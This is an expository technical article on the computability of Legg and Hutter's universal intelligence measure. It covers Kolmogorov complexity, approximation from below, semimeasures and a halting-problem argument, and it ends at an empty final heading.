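# The semicomputability of universal intelligence measures, and the halting problem in evaluating unknown agents

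## Background: an intelligence score over all computable environments

Universal intelligence is a single number for how well an agent does across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The agent may be a program, an animal or a person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what the definitions had in common, and turned the result into mathematics. They describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". No algorithm can compute the number, and how closely an algorithm can approach it depends on the details of the mathematical definition.

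### Actions, observations and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that chooses its next action based on its past actions, observations and rewards. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can.

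The measure uses rewards rather than instructions because a general measure can't assume that the agent understands language. Dog trainers use food for the same reason. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) point out a convenient side effect of this choice. Since the rewards come from the environment, the environment also fixes the goal, so setting the agent a new task only requires writing down a new environment.

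Their worked example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50¢ coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2). A right guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the reward, in dollars, is 1 or 0. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, and no strategy does better. If the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability $p$, two heads come up with probability $p^2$ and one head with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the player should guess 2 once $p$ is above 2/3. But the player doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it from the tosses so far, which is why the agent's choice may depend on the whole history and not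 just on the last round.

Formally, an agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the same history. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, and Legg and Hutter explicitly allow it to be a program, a function that no program can compute, or a human pushing buttons.

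An intelligence score also needs a rule for adding up rewards over time. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring, at 0.2 a cycle, and earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. At cycle 100 the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. At cycle 1,000 the second is ahead, 936 to 900. Researchers usually apply a discount rate, a parameter that shrinks later rewards, but then which agent scores higher depends on the parameter, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single score. They instead restricted the environments, admitting only those whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, however long the interaction lasts.

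The Two Coins Game as described fails this condition because a lucky player could win a dollar every round forever. Paying $2^{-k}$ dollars in round $k$ would fix this, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. A player who always guesses 1 would then have an expected total reward of 1/2 if the coins are fair. In general, $V_\mu^\pi$ denotes the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and under this condition it always lies between 0 and 1.

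### Turing machines and the halting problem

The set of environments also needs a limit. There are uncountably many ways to assign probabilities to histories, and most have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them on a computer. Legg and Hutter therefore include only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments can still behave randomly. For example, a typical infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is not computable, but the probabilities behind it are, since each outcome has probability 1/2.

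Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made "computable" precise by describing an idealised machine. (The Entscheidungsproblem is the problem of finding a mechanical method for deciding which statements of formal logic are provable.) A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that fixes what to write, which way to move and when to stop. It can carry out any computer algorithm, given enough time and tape. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape, as a program, and simulates that machine. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be equivalent to a universal machine.

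The halting problem is the problem of deciding, for any program, whether it will finish or run for ever. No algorithm solves it for all programs. To see why, suppose that a program H always gives the right verdict. Then a programmer could use H to write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program as input and gets H's verdict on whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's verdict on D is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such H exists.

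Running a program and waiting settles whether it halts only if it does halt. A program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next step or run forever.

The usual attribution of the proof to Turing is only roughly right. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem? (2024)* points out that neither the term "halting problem" nor the familiar self-referential proof appears in his work. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and his framework is enough for the modern argument. The printing version arguably suits environments better, since an environment program is only useful if it eventually prints its next answer.

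### Program length as a measure of complexity

To give simple environments more weight, one needs a way to measure simplicity. Fix one universal machine, or equivalently one programming language, as the reference machine $\mathcal{U}$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string of bits $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on the reference machine and then halts:

$$K(x) := \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x\}$$

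where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has a low $K$, because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin tosses will almost certainly have a $K$ of around a trillion, because there aren't enough short programs to go round: there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, and fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than that. Switching to a different reference machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

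An environment's program is a string, so we can number the programs. The complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment is then the length of the shortest program that outputs its number. Legg (2008) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that the number itself would be a poor measure of complexity because an environment can come late in the list without being complicated. For example, the number $2^{1000}$ is enormous but takes only a few characters to describe, whereas a number made of 100 random bits is far smaller and has no description much shorter than itself.

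The score stays finite because the set of valid programs is prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. Suppose a toy machine's only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and we generate a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a given program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$, so the chances here are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A run of tosses can't begin with two different programs, because one would then be the beginning of the other. The outcomes are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The same reasoning applies to any prefix-free set, including infinite ones. Without this condition, the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs could be infinite. If every string of bits were a program, the two 1-bit strings would contribute 1 in total, the four 2-bit strings another 1, and so on for every length.

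### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's score $\Upsilon$ is the sum, over every environment $\mu$ in $E$, of the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$ multiplied by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Because the weights sum to at most 1 and the total reward in each environment is at most 1, $\Upsilon$ lies between 0 and 1.

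Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with $K = 3$ has a weight of 1/8 and one with $K = 10$ has a weight of 1/1,024, so a perfect result in the first counts 128 times as much as one in the second.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments and, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) notes, no average over them can treat them all equally. The argument for giving simple environments more weight is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. When an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong. An agent in an unknown environment is in much the same position as the person taking the test, and under these weights it scores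 higher, on average, if it bets on simple explanations. The weight halves with each extra bit because $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing coins.

### How the score orders some simple agents

Legg and Hutter don't calculate $\Upsilon$ for any agent. They compare a handful of them by reasoning about which environments each could exploit.

An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It collects some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it can't take advantage of any pattern. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. Its expected reward is high in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to specify, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment.

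A very basic learner ranks above both of them. It keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record of reward in the next cycle, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost any environment, simple or complex, has some regularity that such a table can pick up.

The basic learner misses some patterns, and Legg and Hutter describe a small environment to show each one. In the first, the agent can go up or down and receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, but the basic learner misses this because it doesn't track its previous action. A version that keeps statistics on the last two cycles learns to alternate.

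The second environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down and earns $2^{-k}$ (with $k$ now one higher). Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, except for occasional random climbs, while one that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will climb. So the score rises with each added ability, from the random agent to the basic learner, the learner with a longer memory, and finally the one that plans a step ahead.

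This ordering is plausible, but the argument for it is loose. An agent with a longer memory has a larger table to fill before its statistics are reliable, so it may learn more slowly, and lose reward, in environments where the short memory was enough. Legg and Hutter write that the improved agent does better "in general", but they don't prove that its weighted sum is higher. They also concede that it is usually hard to determine which of two more complex agents scores higher. They are unsure how humans would score. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, so the human score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms.

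Legg points out that an agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… outscores Deep Blue, a result he finds counterintuitive. This happens because environments built on those two sequences have very short programs and chess does not. The score gives simple problems a lot of weight, so a system that can't solve them gets little credit for solving a hard one.

### Where the measure came from

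The weighting by program length is older than the measure. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used it to predict a sequence of bits drawn from an unknown but computable probability distribution. He gave each possible beginning $x$ the probability that a universal machine, running a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, outputs a sequence that starts with $x$. Beginnings that some short program produces get a high probability, which builds Occam's razor into the predictions. Solomonoff later proved that if the true distribution is $\mu$, the expected squared errors of a predictor of this kind total at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$ over the whole infinite sequence, or about 0.35 for each bit of $\mu$'s complexity. This result covers only a passive observer, whose predictions have no effect on what comes next.

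Hutter extended the idea to agents that act. An agent that knew its environment could search through all possible futures and pick the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, does the same search, but it doesn't know the true environment, so it uses a mixture of all environments with weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The theory of AIXI included an ordering of agents by intelligence, with AIXI at the top, and Legg and Hutter derived $\Upsilon$ from that ordering. An agent's score under $\Upsilon$ is, in effect, its expected reward in AIXI's mixture. They published a short description in 2005 and the full account in 2007.

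Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are both incomputable, and so is $\Upsilon$. Weighting an environment correctly requires the length of its shortest program. Finding some program that works may be easy, but showing that no shorter one works requires knowing what all the shorter ones do. Some of those may still be running and might yet produce the right output, so this runs into the halting problem again. Legg and Hutter accept that any workable test would have to replace $K$ with something computable and try the agent on a finite sample of environments. They present $\Upsilon$ itself as a definition of machine intelligence and "not a practical test", on the grounds that $K$ is not computable.

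## What approximation from below means and which definitions allow it

A program can approximate some uncomputable numbers from below by printing a rising series of lower bounds that converges to the number. For some others, no program's output ever converges to the right value. Papers on universal intelligence usually treat Υ as a number that can be approximated. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it "only asymptotically computable". Whether an algorithm can approximate Υ from below depends on the agent, the sign of the rewards, which environments are in the sum, and how the score treats an environment that stops responding.

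### Four grades of computability

For an unknown number, such as an agent's score, we can ask whether it is above a fraction $q$ and whether it is below $q$. An algorithm can confirm a statement if it stops with a "yes" whenever the statement is true. When the statement is false, it may run forever. For example, running a program confirms that it halts if it does, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that a program never halts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, connect the grades of computability to these two questions about $q$.

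| Grade | "The value is above $q$" | "The value is below $q$" |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | An algorithm can confirm it | An algorithm can confirm it |
| Lower semicomputable | An algorithm can confirm it | An algorithm can only refute it |
| Upper semicomputable | An algorithm can only refute it | An algorithm can confirm it |
| Limit computable | An algorithm's guess settles eventually, without any signal that it has | The same |

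If an algorithm can confirm both kinds of statement, it can try many values of $q$ in parallel and trap the number in an interval as narrow as anyone asks for. That is what "computable" means for a real number. (Leike and Hutter's table strictly requires a definite yes or no for every $q$. The difference only arises when the value is exactly $q$, because then neither statement is true and an algorithm waiting to confirm one of them never stops.)

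A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising sequence of values that converges to it. Each value is a lower bound, but how far it is below the true value may be unknown. Every computable number is also lower semicomputable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs the sequence by taking, for each $k$, an estimate with error at most $1/k$, subtracting $1/k$, and keeping the largest result so far.

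Kolmogorov complexity is upper semicomputable. We can approximate $K(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ and halted. This estimate might fall from 900 bits to 640 and then to 212. It eventually stops falling, but a shorter program could always still be running. Since the estimate of $K$ only falls, the estimate of the weight $2^{-K}$ only rises.

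This affects a common explanation of why Υ is incomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes it to the incomputability of $K$, which it traces to the halting problem. That doesn't prove Υ is incomputable, because a sum can be computable even when its terms aren't (take an uncomputable $x$ and add $1-x$). The incomputability of $K$ also doesn't prevent approximation from below, because every error in the estimate of $K$ makes the weight too small.

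Limit computability is weaker. An algorithm prints values that converge to the right one but may go up and down on the way, so an early value is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any time and still get an answer. The answer is close to the right value if the program ran long enough, but the user can't tell whether it did. Leike and Hutter argue that any theoretical ideal of an agent should be at least limit computable, because a computer can't converge on the answer for anything less computable unless it has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts.

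The terms vary between papers. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) uses "enumerable" for lower semicomputable and "approximable" for limit computable. "Approximable" can therefore mean either that there is a sequence of lower bounds or only that there is a sequence that converges.

### A running total for Υ

Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by going through environment programs from short to long, since the short ones contribute most. A tester who ran them one at a time would soon get stuck, because some program near the start of the list will compute forever without producing its first observation.

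The standard remedy is to run the programs in parallel. The version below takes a method that Leike and Hutter describe for sequence prediction and adapts it to agents. This adaptation does not appear in their papers.

1. List the environment programs in order of length.
2. At stage $t$, run each of the first $t$ programs against a fresh copy of the agent for $t$ computation steps, counting the agent's own steps too.
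3. Multiply the rewards that each program has paid within those steps by the program's weight.
4. Add up the results, print the total, and go on to stage $t+1$.

If an environment uses coin tosses, the approximation at stage $t$ averages the rewards over every possible sequence of $t$ tosses. The same method works for an agent that randomises.

Each new stage adds one more program and runs every program for one more step. Neither change can lower the total, because rewards are never negative and no later step cancels an earlier reward. The total also never exceeds the true score, since it includes only rewards that the agent earns. And it gets arbitrarily close to the true score. Finitely many rewards make up all but an arbitrarily small part of that score, and each arrives after finitely many steps, so some stage includes them all.

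Suppose that a toy machine has only four environment programs, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The agent earns 0.6 in the first after 3 steps, 0.8 in the second after 40, and 1.0 in the third after a million. The fourth never answers. The running total is 0 at first, then:

| Stage | New contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
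| 1,000,000 | 1/8 × 1.0 = 0.125 | 0.625 |

From stage 40 to stage 999,999 the total stays at 0.50, as it would if the third program never returned an answer. From stage 1,000,000 on, the total equals the true score, 0.625, but the output doesn't show this, because the fourth program could in principle still add up to 0.125. So the procedure confirms after a million stages that the score is above 0.6, but it never confirms that the score is below 0.7, although that is also true. No procedure can remove this kind of uncertainty for Υ in general.

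The weights in the toy example are known from the start, but in the formula for Υ the weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which is not computable. The procedure therefore computes the weight from the shortest description it has found so far and raises it whenever it finds a shorter one. The estimates of the weight and the reward never decrease, so their product never decreases either.

### What the agent and the rewards must be like

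The procedure runs copies of the agent, so it needs the agent as a program. Legg and Hutter's definition also allows agents that no program can compute, and approximation from below fails for some of them. Consider an environment that gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if the agent plays 1 and nothing if it plays 0. Number all programs, and let the agent play 1 in round $k$ exactly when program $k$ never halts. An algorithm can approach this agent's total reward from above by starting at 1 and subtracting $2^{-k}$ whenever program $k$ halts. If another algorithm could approach it from below, the two together could compute the total to any accuracy. The total's binary digits show which programs halt, so this would solve the halting problem.

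Approximation from below also requires that rewards not be negative. If the third program in the toy example gives a reward of -1.0 instead of 1.0, the running total goes from 0.30 to 0.50 and then falls to 0.375. Anyone who concluded at stage 40 that the score was above 0.4 would have been wrong. The score is still limit computable, because an algorithm can total the gains and losses separately. Each total rises to its true value, so their difference converges, though it may go up and down. If every reward is zero or negative, the running total only falls and the score is upper semicomputable.

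Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all nonnegative. Leike and Hutter note that this leaves the best policy unchanged when the environment is certain to go on forever, but it can change the best policy when the environment might stop. Suppose that one action ends the interaction at once with no further reward, while the other gives a reward of −0.1 and ends it one cycle later. Stopping at once is better, because 0 is more than −0.1. Adding 1 to every reward raises the second action's total to 0.9, while stopping at once still earns 0 because there is no reward to add 1 to.

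Legg and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their definition meets this condition. Their choice of environments causes more trouble.

### Measures and semimeasures

The first step of the procedure assumes that we can list the environments. Legg and Hutter's set $E$ contains computable probability measures, which are rules whose probabilities for the next observation and reward always add up to exactly 1. Many programs don't define such a rule. If a program tosses coins and, for some outcomes, runs forever without answering, the probabilities of its possible answers might add up to only 0.95.

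A semimeasure allows for this shortfall. For sequences of symbols, it is a function $\nu$ that gives each beginning $x$ a probability with

$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. A measure is the special case in which the two sides are always equal and the empty beginning has probability 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example with bits. With probability 1/2 the sequence ends before its first symbol, and otherwise it is an endless run of fair coin tosses. The empty beginning has probability 1, but the beginnings 0 and 1 have probability 1/4 each, so half the probability is missing.

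Semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below are easy to list, because every program that tosses coins and prints symbols defines one, so a list of programs is also a list of semimeasures. *On Gács' quantum algorithmic entropy* (2014) states this as a theorem. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can pick out which of these semimeasures are measures. For any program $p$, we can build an environment that first runs $p$ and, if $p$ halts, answers 0 in every cycle from then on. This environment defines a measure if and only if $p$ halts, so a reliable test for measures would solve the halting problem.

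No algorithm can list at least one program for each measure in $E$ and no programs for other measures, even if it avoids testing every program. A short argument shows this, though none of these papers gives it for $E$. Suppose that such a list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3, \ldots$ exists. Then we can build a new environment that never gives any reward and shows the agent one bit per cycle, whatever the agent does. In cycle $k$ it estimates how likely each bit is under $\mu_k$, given the history so far and some fixed sequence of actions, and shows a bit to which $\mu_k$ gives a probability of at most 2/3. A rough estimate is enough to find one, because at least one of the two bits has probability 1/2 or less. The new environment is computable, always produces an output, and gives a total reward of 0, so it belongs to $E$. But it shows its chosen bit in cycle $k$ with certainty and $\mu_k$ doesn't,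 so it differs from every measure in the list.

Legg and Hutter write that the set of computable measures "can be enumerated", citing Theorem 4.3.1 in Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. If "enumerated" only means that the measures can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the statement is true, but no program could use the numbering to find the environments. Defining $K(\mu)$ as the complexity of the environment's number would then not serve its purpose, because a short description of the number would no longer lead to a program for the environment. If "enumerated" means that an algorithm can produce the list, the statement is false for measures, though the enumeration theorem does hold for semimeasures.

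The natural fix is to number all semimeasures and define $K$ with that numbering. The sum can then run over all of them or only over the measures. Restricting it to measures is closer to what Legg and Hutter wrote, but the procedure for approximating from below then no longer works. In the toy example, the first program gives a reward of 0.6 after 3 steps. Before adding 0.30 to the total, the algorithm would have to verify that this program will also produce output in every later cycle. It cannot verify this in a finite run, nor can it detect that the program has permanently stopped producing output if that happens.

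Summing over all semimeasures avoids the problem. Leike and Hutter define their class of environments this way, with the added condition that an environment's response can't depend on the agent's later actions. The resulting score differs from Legg and Hutter's because it also counts rewards from environments that later stop responding.

Legg and Hutter's other condition, that an environment's rewards never total more than 1, needs a less drastic change. An algorithm can't check in advance whether any given program meets this condition, but it can enforce the condition by adding a few lines to each program that track the total and set all further rewards to zero once the next one would take the total above 1. Programs that already meet the condition behave as before.

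### What the restriction costs in Solomonoff's predictor

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter work out how much the treatment of non-answering programs matters for sequence prediction. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability his predictor gives to a sequence beginning with $x$. It is a semimeasure because some programs print a few symbols and then no more. Leike and Hutter consider four versions of $M$: the plain one, a normalised one that rescales the probabilities at each step to add up to 1, one that counts only programs that print forever, and a normalised form of that third version.

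| Version of the prior | Probability of a beginning | Probability of a continuation, given the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| Normalised | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Only programs that print for ever | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| Only programs that print for ever, normalised | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

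Each entry is the best possible, although for the last two rows Leike and Hutter prove this only for a specially constructed universal machine.

For the plain version, an algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell}$ each time a program of length $\ell$ has printed $x$. The running total is always a lower bound on $M(x)$, and lower bounds are the best an algorithm can do, because $M$ is not computable. If it were, a program could generate a sequence by always choosing whichever bit is less likely under $M$. Each choice would at least halve the probability, so the first $t$ bits would have probability at most $2^{-t}$. But this program has some fixed length $\ell$ and contributes $2^{-\ell}$ to the probability of every beginning of the sequence, so that probability can't fall below $2^{-\ell}$. These bounds contradict each other once $t$ is larger than $\ell$.

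Predicting the next bit requires the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, which can fall even while the approximations to both terms rise. If the numerator stays at 0.1 while the denominator rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the numerator then rises to 0.3, the ratio rises to 0.75. An agent's score avoids this problem because it covers the whole interaction from the first cycle, so there is no earlier history to divide by.

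Normalising also involves division, but the normalised prior can't be lower semicomputable for a deeper reason. Leike and Hutter use the fact that any lower semicomputable measure is computable. Suppose there are two possible symbols and the lower bounds on their probabilities have reached 0.55 and 0.40. The first symbol's probability is then between 0.55 and 0.60. In a measure the two probabilities must sum to 1, so the bounds eventually account for the remaining 0.05 and the gap closes. In a semimeasure the probabilities may sum to less than 1, and nobody can tell whether the bounds will rise further. This possible shortfall allows a semimeasure to be approximated from below without being computable.

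The closest parallel to a Υ restricted to measures is the unnormalised prior that counts only programs that print for ever. Leike and Hutter's special machine has, for each number $n$, a program that prints a label for $n$ and then starts an endless series of searches, printing a 0 each time one succeeds. The program counts towards the prior only if every search succeeds, because a search that never ends stops the printing. They choose the searches so that no algorithm can determine, even in the limit, for which $n$ they all succeed, and then show that an algorithm that could approximate the restricted prior could determine this. The corresponding result for Υ seems likely, since an environment can copy these programs and give a reward in its first cycle, but none of these papers proves it.

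### Rewards from an environment that stops

Once environments are allowed to fall silent, "expected total reward" has two possible meanings. In this notation $h$ is a history of $m$ cycles, $r_k$ is the reward in cycle $k$ of that history, and $\nu^\pi(h)$ is the probability that the agent $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ produce it. Leaving out discounting, the two definitions are

$$V_\nu^\pi = \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{h} (r_1 + \dots + r_m)\,\nu^\pi(h), \qquad W_\nu^\pi = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h} r_m\,\nu^\pi(h)$$

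Leike and Hutter call $V$ the iterative value and $W$ the recursive value. $W$ includes each reward as soon as it arrives. To compute $V$, we take the total reward after $m$ cycles, weight it by the probability of getting that far, and let $m$ grow to infinity, so $V$ includes only rewards in histories that never stop. For a measure, the two values are equal.

Their example has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. The second gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. The first action has the higher expected reward, but its iterative value is 0 because no history that begins with it lasts beyond the first cycle. The second action has an iterative value of 0.01. An agent that maximises $V$ would therefore give up 99% of the reward to keep the environment running.

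$V$ is also harder to approximate. As $m$ grows, the rewards in the sum rise but the probabilities fall, so the sum can move either way, and a single early stop cancels all the reward the agent has earned. In $W$ the sum never falls, because every new term is zero or more. Leike and Hutter adopted the recursive version in their AIXI paper mainly because it is easier to approximate. With it, for any chosen margin, some limit computable agent comes within that margin of the best possible value.

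The pieces now fit together for Υ, which Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), treat as the agent's value in the weighted mixture of environments. Written out with the recursive value and with every semimeasure $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ in the list (each one wrapped so that its rewards total at most 1), it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-K(i)} \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h} r_m\,\nu_i^\pi(h)$$

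If the agent is computable and the rewards aren't negative, every factor in this sum is non-negative and an algorithm can approximate each one from below, so the sum is lower semicomputable. This is an inference from the results above, and none of the papers states it for Υ in this form.

Wyeth and Hutter prove a closely related theorem about the value in a single environment, which covers utility functions much more general than a sum of rewards. It requires the utility to be continuous, meaning roughly that what happens very late can only change it a little. Legg and Hutter's undiscounted total doesn't satisfy this. For example, suppose an environment gives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ in the first cycle $t$ in which the agent presses a button. The total never exceeds 1, but an agent that has waited a million cycles may still end up with almost 1 or with nothing. The conclusion still holds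 because the direct argument from the sum doesn't need continuity.

### Reading the missing probability as death or as ignorance

Under the recursive value, if a program stops producing output, the agent keeps the reward it has earned and gets no more. Wyeth and Hutter call this the death interpretation and describe it as the mainstream view in work on AIXI. They also describe an alternative, in which the missing probability is a defect of the hypothesis, because something does happen next and the program fails to predict it.

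On that reading, a semimeasure represents the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each measure in the set distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter get a single number from the set by using the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive probabilities. For a semimeasure, the integral equals the lowest expected value under any measure in the set, which is the worst case over all the ways of distributing the missing probability.

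They compare the readings in a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 1/2 chance that the environment terminates before paying. The reward in cycle $t$ is discounted by $2^{-t}$. If silence is death, always choosing action 1 is worth

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$$

and always choosing action 2 is worth

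$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

If we read the program's silence as ignorance, the worst case after it falls silent is a reward of 1 in each cycle, since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that the value of action 2 is then higher than 2/3. Working it out gives 4/3, which is a guaranteed 1, as with the safe action, plus an expected extra 1/3 from the cycles that really pay 2. Action 2 now beats action 1, so the choice of reading can reverse the ranking of two agents.

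The reversal depends on 0 not being a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the pessimistic value under ignorance equals the recursive value under death, because the worst possible continuation gives zero reward. An agent's score is therefore the same under both interpretations when rewards range from 0 to 1, including 0.

The readings again give different results when rewards can be negative. In the toy example where the third program takes away 1.0, suppose that each program's total can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Under ignorance, a program that hasn't answered yet counts as −1. The running total starts at −1, rises to −0.20 at stage 3 and to 0.25 at stage 40, and stays there when the third program's total turns out to be −1. It never falls, because no answer can be lower than the −1 already assumed. Under death, the same agent scores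 0.375, but the running total reaches 0.50 before falling to that value. More generally, under ignorance with discounted rewards, one can raise all utilities by a constant until none is negative, apply Wyeth and Hutter's theorem, and subtract the constant again, so the value in a given environment remains lower semicomputable. This extension is again an inference from their theorem.

Better computability is a weak reason to believe one reading over the other. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match an agent's actual chance of dying. They concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to normalise the probabilities instead. Solomonoff's normalisation is the most common proposal, but it turns the prior into a measure that can no longer be approximated from below.

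## Why no approximation comes with a known error

A running total that rises towards the score needs a known margin of error to be a usable measurement. No algorithm can guarantee a margin as small as the tester asks for, because a precise enough value of Υ would solve the halting problem.

### A reward that depends on whether a program halts

The proof is simplest for a version of the measure that sums over programs instead of environments:

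$$\Upsilon_{\mathcal U}(\pi) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}\, V_p^\pi$$

Here $p$ ranges over all environment programs on the reference machine. Several programs may define the same environment, and each adds its own term. Legg and Veness base their sampling test on this version because coin tosses produce program $p$ with probability exactly $2^{-\ell(p)}$.

A programmer can wrap any program $q$ in an environment program $e_q$ that ignores the agent and runs $q$ first. If $q$ halts, $e_q$ gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and 0 in every later cycle. If $q$ runs forever, $e_q$ never produces output and gives no reward. The wrapper adds a fixed number of bits, $c$, so $e_q$ has weight $w = 2^{-(\ell(q)+c)}$. It therefore adds $w$ to the agent's score if $q$ halts and nothing if it doesn't.

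Now suppose that someone guarantees that the score lies between two fractions $a$ and $b$, which are less than $w$ apart. Then we can decide whether $q$ halts:

1. Run the approximation from below until the running total exceeds $b - w$. This must happen eventually, because the total rises to the score, the score is at least $a$, and $a$ is greater than $b - w$.
2. Check whether $e_q$ has paid its reward.
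3. If it has, $q$ halts. If it hasn't, $q$ never halts, because a later payment would add $w$ to a total that is already above $b - w$, and the score would end up above $b$.

In the four-program example from the previous section, suppose that the third and fourth programs are both all-or-nothing, and that someone guarantees that the score is between 0.60 and 0.65. Each of the two has a weight of 0.125, so the tester waits until the total exceeds 0.65 − 0.125 = 0.525. At stage 1,000,000, the third program gives its reward and the total reaches 0.625. A reward from the fourth program would bring the total to 0.75, which is above the guaranteed range, so the tester can conclude that the fourth program never gives one.

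No algorithm decides halting for every $q$, so no algorithm can return the score to whatever accuracy is requested. The argument applies to every computable agent that always answers. Since $e_q$ ignores the agent, even an agent that takes the same action in every cycle has an uncomputable score.

A precise enough value of one agent's score would settle many questions. One is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let $q$ check the even numbers in order and halt at the first exception. If the wrapped program is 300 bits long, its weight is about $5 \times 10^{-91}$, so anyone who knew some agent's score to about 91 decimal places could find out whether the conjecture is true.

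The same figures show that the argument hardly applies to rough estimates. An interval 0.01 wide is enough to decide whether a program halts only if its wrapped version is 6 bits or shorter, and on most machines the wrapping alone takes more than that. So the proof rules out a method that reaches every accuracy, but it doesn't rule out proving the first two decimals of a particular agent's score on a particular machine.

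### When each environment counts only once

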